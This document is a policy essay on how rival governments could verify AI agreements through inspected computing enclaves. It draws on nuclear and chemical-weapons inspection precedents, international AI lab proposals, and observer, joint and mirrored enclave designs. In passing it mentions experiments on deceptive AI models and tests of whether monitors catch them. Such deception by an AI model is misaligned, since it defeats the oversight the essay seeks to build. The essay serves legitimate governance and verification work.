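Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on equipment that monitors facilities after they leave. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide. A seal shows the next inspector whether somebody has opened a container, but does not lock it. Inspectors could seal an enclave's unused network ports and point cameras at its server cabinets. But a host can start a different program without touching a seal or appearing on camera, so this equipment would be more useful for verifying that the enclave is isolated than for verifying which jobs ran.

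The host state keeps considerable control over nuclear inspections. Under the model agreement published by the Federation of American Scientists, the IAEA must obtain the state's consent to each inspector and propose someone else if the state objects. The state can also keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises for inspectors to examine there. Routine inspections require 24 hours' notice in some cases and a week's in others, according to slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). The state may send escorts, provided they do not delay the inspectors.

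An enclave could adopt most of these rules. For example, inspectors could read a company's code on the host's premises without taking a copy. A day's notice would be more of a problem, because an operator can stop a training run and delete its files in minutes, while a day is usually too short to move a large quantity of nuclear material without leaving traces. Inspectors would need either continuous monitoring or logs whose hashes they already held.

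The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which lets one member demand an inspection of a site in another. Scher notes that members cannot refuse such an inspection, though none has ever requested one. The procedure's detailed rules are therefore untested in a real dispute.

The rules can also give the inspected state five days' notice before inspectors enter a site. The state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country, and may take up to 108 more hours to let the team in, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Inspectors watch the exits in the meantime and may examine departing vehicles, but they may not search people or their private cars. That restriction makes sense when the concern is tanks of chemicals, but it would be a serious gap at an enclave, where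 someone could walk out with a model on a drive.

Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host hide unrelated secrets but requires it to address the suspicion that prompted the visit. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of buildings. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the question another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

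Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of inspecting an enclave. An AI agreement would have to specify what the host may hide, such as patients' records and model weights, and what it must show, such as job logs and network connections. The duty to offer other evidence when something is hidden would still be useful. For example, a host that refused to show a model's weights could let inspectors choose a declared job and watch the host rerun it.

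Random selection can work well even when inspectors see only a small part of a site. Suppose an enclave has 200 server cabinets and the host is using ten of them for a forbidden job. If inspectors choose 20 cabinets at random, they have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If they choose 40, the chance rises to about 90%. The host must not be able to stop the job after the cabinets are chosen but before they are inspected, so the inspectors would need to freeze the machines' state or already have independent recordings of their activity.

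### One device that both sides trust

Inspecting a nuclear warhead poses a problem very similar to that of checking a secret model. Before a country dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that it is real, but the measurements that would prove this could also reveal how the warhead works.

An information barrier is a device that takes a warhead's measurements and shows the inspector only whether the warhead passed. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes a version that compares the warhead with a trusted example. Inspectors could obtain the example by making an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site and picking a warhead from an active missile. Random selection makes it harder for the host to supply a fake, because it cannot prepare one for every missile.

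Both the host and the inspector have to trust the device. The host fears that it will secretly record the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has altered it to accept fakes. Arms-control specialists call the host's checks "certification" and the inspector's checks "authentication". These checks can undermine each other, since the host may need to open the device to certify it and could tamper with it while it is open.

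The New START treaty between the United States and Russia dealt with this for much simpler equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the procedure for equipment that inspectors supplied:

1. The inspectors sent copies of the equipment to the host country 30 days before the inspection.
2. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling the equipment it would use, with an inspector present.
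3. The host stored the equipment between inspections.

A device for checking warheads would need stricter authentication because it would be more complicated. Fear of leaks has kept such devices out of practical use for more than 50 years, according to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018). *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that no country has tried to dismantle warheads verifiably under an agreement with another. It favors simple analog electronics, partly because nobody can now fully inspect the tiny circuits of a modern digital chip.

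This is discouraging for AI, where the device would almost certainly be digital. A gateway that fingerprints files, or a program that checks a company's code and outputs only "compliant" or "not compliant", has to run on a modern processor. To reduce the risk, the inspectors could build ten identical devices and let the host choose nine to take apart. If the inspectors had tampered with one device, the host would have a 90% chance of opening it, but would detect the tampering only if it was visible. The inspectors would have to guard the remaining device with seals and cameras from then on.

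### What the proposals would permit

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model for an international AI laboratory. It dates from 1954, sits on the border between France and Switzerland, and has an agreement with Switzerland on its legal status, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). It belongs to its member states, so no single government runs it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several possible versions of a "CERN for AI". One would only provide computing for large research projects, another would train frontier models, and a third would work on public goods such as clean energy. A "CERN for AI Safety" would study how to understand and control AI systems, which makes it the best fit for experiments on deceptive or dangerous models. CERN is an imperfect precedent for a secure enclave, because its research is not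 secret and thousands of physicists from around the world take part in its experiments.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a much more exclusive laboratory, the only one in the world with permission to develop advanced AI. MAGIC's members would ban training runs everywhere else above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations. By the earlier estimate, the whole Frontier supercomputer could reach that limit in about two and a half days. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and have no internet connection. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and agree not to do similar work after leaving.

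A single laboratory would simplify inspection, because any large training run elsewhere would be a violation. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that it could slow safety research by limiting the variety of approaches. Their suggested alternative is a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, though a network would be harder to secure.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave computers in the countries that own them. The United States and China would form its initial executive council, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs inspections. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored facility. Runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

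International inspectors could review the code and training data but could not take away data or storage devices. Military and other sensitive facilities could rely more on automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. The technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medicine, even for runs above the general limit.

The draft would affect the hospital team less than one might expect. Its 100 megabytes of patient text come to about 25 million tokens, so training a 7-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 10¹⁸ operations:

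6 × 7 billion parameters × 25 million tokens = about 10¹⁸

That is one ten-thousandth of the level at which a run would need inspectors' approval. But Frontier is far larger than 16 H100s, so inspectors would monitor it anyway, and the hospital would want to know how much of its work they could see.

Under the same draft, research that could make AI more powerful or harder to monitor would be either banned or "controlled", meaning allowed under monitoring. Scher later described 28 ways to enforce such limits. Organizations could register plans for controlled research in advance, host full-time auditors and have AI software review their code. High-risk researchers might have to work in secured rooms without personal devices. Together, these measures would make a laboratory much like a secure enclave, with an international body approving the projects.

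| Proposal | Restricted research it would permit | Where | Under whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI Safety | Research on understanding and controlling AI | A shared laboratory | Member states, if it followed CERN |
| MAGIC | Advanced AI research, with a focus on safe designs | One secure site in a neutral country | A multinational consortium |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Controlled research and approved exceptions | Declared facilities in each country | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
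| Scher's 28 measures | Controlled research, after review | Declared organizations | A verification authority of unspecified design |

Other reports focus on how to verify whatever rules governments choose. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If one layer failed, the others might still expose a violation. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attack. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware. The Initiative thinks rules on AI work in data centers could be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

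*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready to use now but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which is meant to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

Some pilots have begun. The engineering company Amodo is building a system that reruns AI work on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, and the startup Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its verification tools inside a research cluster. These are the companies' own descriptions, taken from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid's test should be especially informative because the attacking team controls the test plan and publishes the failures.

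The diplomacy is at an earlier stage. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the United States proposed the system in September 2026 and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports a separate agreement in July, but creating an organization does not in itself give anyone the right to inspect a computer. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says China still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks. American inspectors might therefore have no obvious counterpart.

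Researchers from the United States and China are working on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss turning broad safety goals into specific claims that an outsider can check. They caution that more research and testing are needed to find arrangements both governments would accept.

### Obstacles and possible answers

An enclave's rules may exclude the people most interested in inspecting it. NIH bars institutions in China from its controlled-access data, and Oak Ridge refuses accounts to citizens of several other countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem by keeping citizens of both the accusing and the accused state off a challenge inspection team. Member states also receive proposed inspectors' names and nationalities and have 30 days to respond, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention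 Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*.

An AI agreement could likewise use inspectors from third countries, but rivals may trust only their own staff. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues want both American and Chinese inspectors at each site. Inspectors need less access than researchers. A Chinese inspector could check seals and job records at Oak Ridge without an account on Frontier, as long as the records contained no patients' names.

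Export controls are a broader barrier because they can cover the models themselves. In the United States, showing a controlled model to a foreign inspector could count as a "deemed export" and require a license. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In October, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

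Both governments could write a license for inspectors into the agreement. They could also give inspectors only pass-or-fail answers, which would be easier to license than weights or code. The Chinese draft would not restrict access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so foreign researchers might be able to query a Chinese model they could not legally copy. Negotiators may find it hard to raise export controls, though, as Stanciuc reports that the September talks left out controls on chip exports.

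The host's police or soldiers can seize the machine even if an agreement on legal status like CERN's makes that unlawful. The partners could encrypt stored models and split the key between them, so that the host could not decrypt the files alone. The host could still capture whatever the machine was using when it was seized, perhaps by attacking the memory directly. A neutral location would reduce each rival's fear of the other, but both would then depend on a third government to protect the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to impose costs on their rivals. The safest course is to keep in the enclave only models whose loss every partner could tolerate.

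Joint research could also teach participants things their partners would rather they did not know. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that looks for a way to make a model easier to understand and finds how to get the same ability from a smaller one. Anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models could make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that the laboratory vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

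Vetting would control papers and files, but not what visiting scientists remember. Partners could choose projects whose results help defenders more than attackers, such as tests of whether a monitor catches a deceptive model. They could also exchange the scores without the training methods. But it is hard to decide in advance which research is safe to share, and each government would have a reason to label its rival's most useful work as dangerous.

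Companies will raise a similar objection about trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared losing its secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the inspections to protect commercial information. Most research enclaves would be too small to be inspected under that rule, so governments would have to include them because of what they hold.

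### Three ways to organize oversight

A national enclave with foreign observers would require the least change. The host would run the machine, and the observers would check seals, watch the doors and receive copies of the log hashes. Permanent observers are practical, at least within one country. According to Scher, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The weakness is that the host would still control the building, the staff and most of the equipment that produces the evidence.

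In a jointly run enclave, staff from both sides would have to act together to open the server room, start a job or release a file. This would make it much harder for a single government to falsify the records. A joint enclave would also be the slowest arrangement to set up, because the partners would have to agree on a site, a budget, export licenses and rules for resolving disputes, and accept the risk of seizure. Joint control would poorly suit a machine like Frontier, because hundreds of unrelated projects would have to wait for two governments to agree on maintenance.

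With mirrored enclaves, two countries would each build an enclave to a common design. They would run the same experiments, exchange results and records, and be able to rerun jobs from each other's logs. This is compatible with Dong's argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that tamper-evident records need not stay with the developer alone.

Rerunning a modest sample would catch widespread cheating. Suppose 5% of the jobs in a log are false and the other country reruns 60 chosen at random:

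1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = about 95%

The sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. Before rerunning any jobs, the two sides would have to agree on how closely results must match, because the same AI program can give slightly different answers on different runs. A rerun also requires the same model and data, so the method suits openly available models but not patients' records or a company's secret weights. It also tests only the jobs in the log, so it would miss any job that the host never recorded.

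| | National enclave with observers | Jointly run enclave | Mirrored enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the machine | Host | Both sides together | Each side controls its own |
| Isolation and entry | Observers check | Both sides control | Little evidence without visits |
| Jobs | Logs, meters and some reruns | Joint approval of every job | Reruns of declared jobs |
| Outputs | Monitored gateway | Joint approval of every release | Only the files each side declares |
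| Undeclared enclaves | Needs outside evidence | Needs outside evidence | Needs outside evidence |
| Risk of seizure | Little for observers, who own nothing there | High for the partner that is not the host | Low |
| Best first use | Research the host already does | Small tests on models both could afford to lose | Safety experiments on open models |

Mirrored enclaves look like the best starting point for rival countries. Neither country would have to admit the other's staff or hand over a secret model, and both would practice comparing records. If they later wanted to study restricted models, they could add observers at each site. A jointly run enclave makes more sense between allies, or for a small cluster that holds shared test equipment and no valuable weights.

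Friendly countries could try the observer arrangement first. British inspectors might spend a month at an American enclave while its staff secretly attempted a few violations, such as connecting a hidden cable, lending out an account or mislabeling a job. The teams could then swap roles and publish how many violations each had found. Amodo cites a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.
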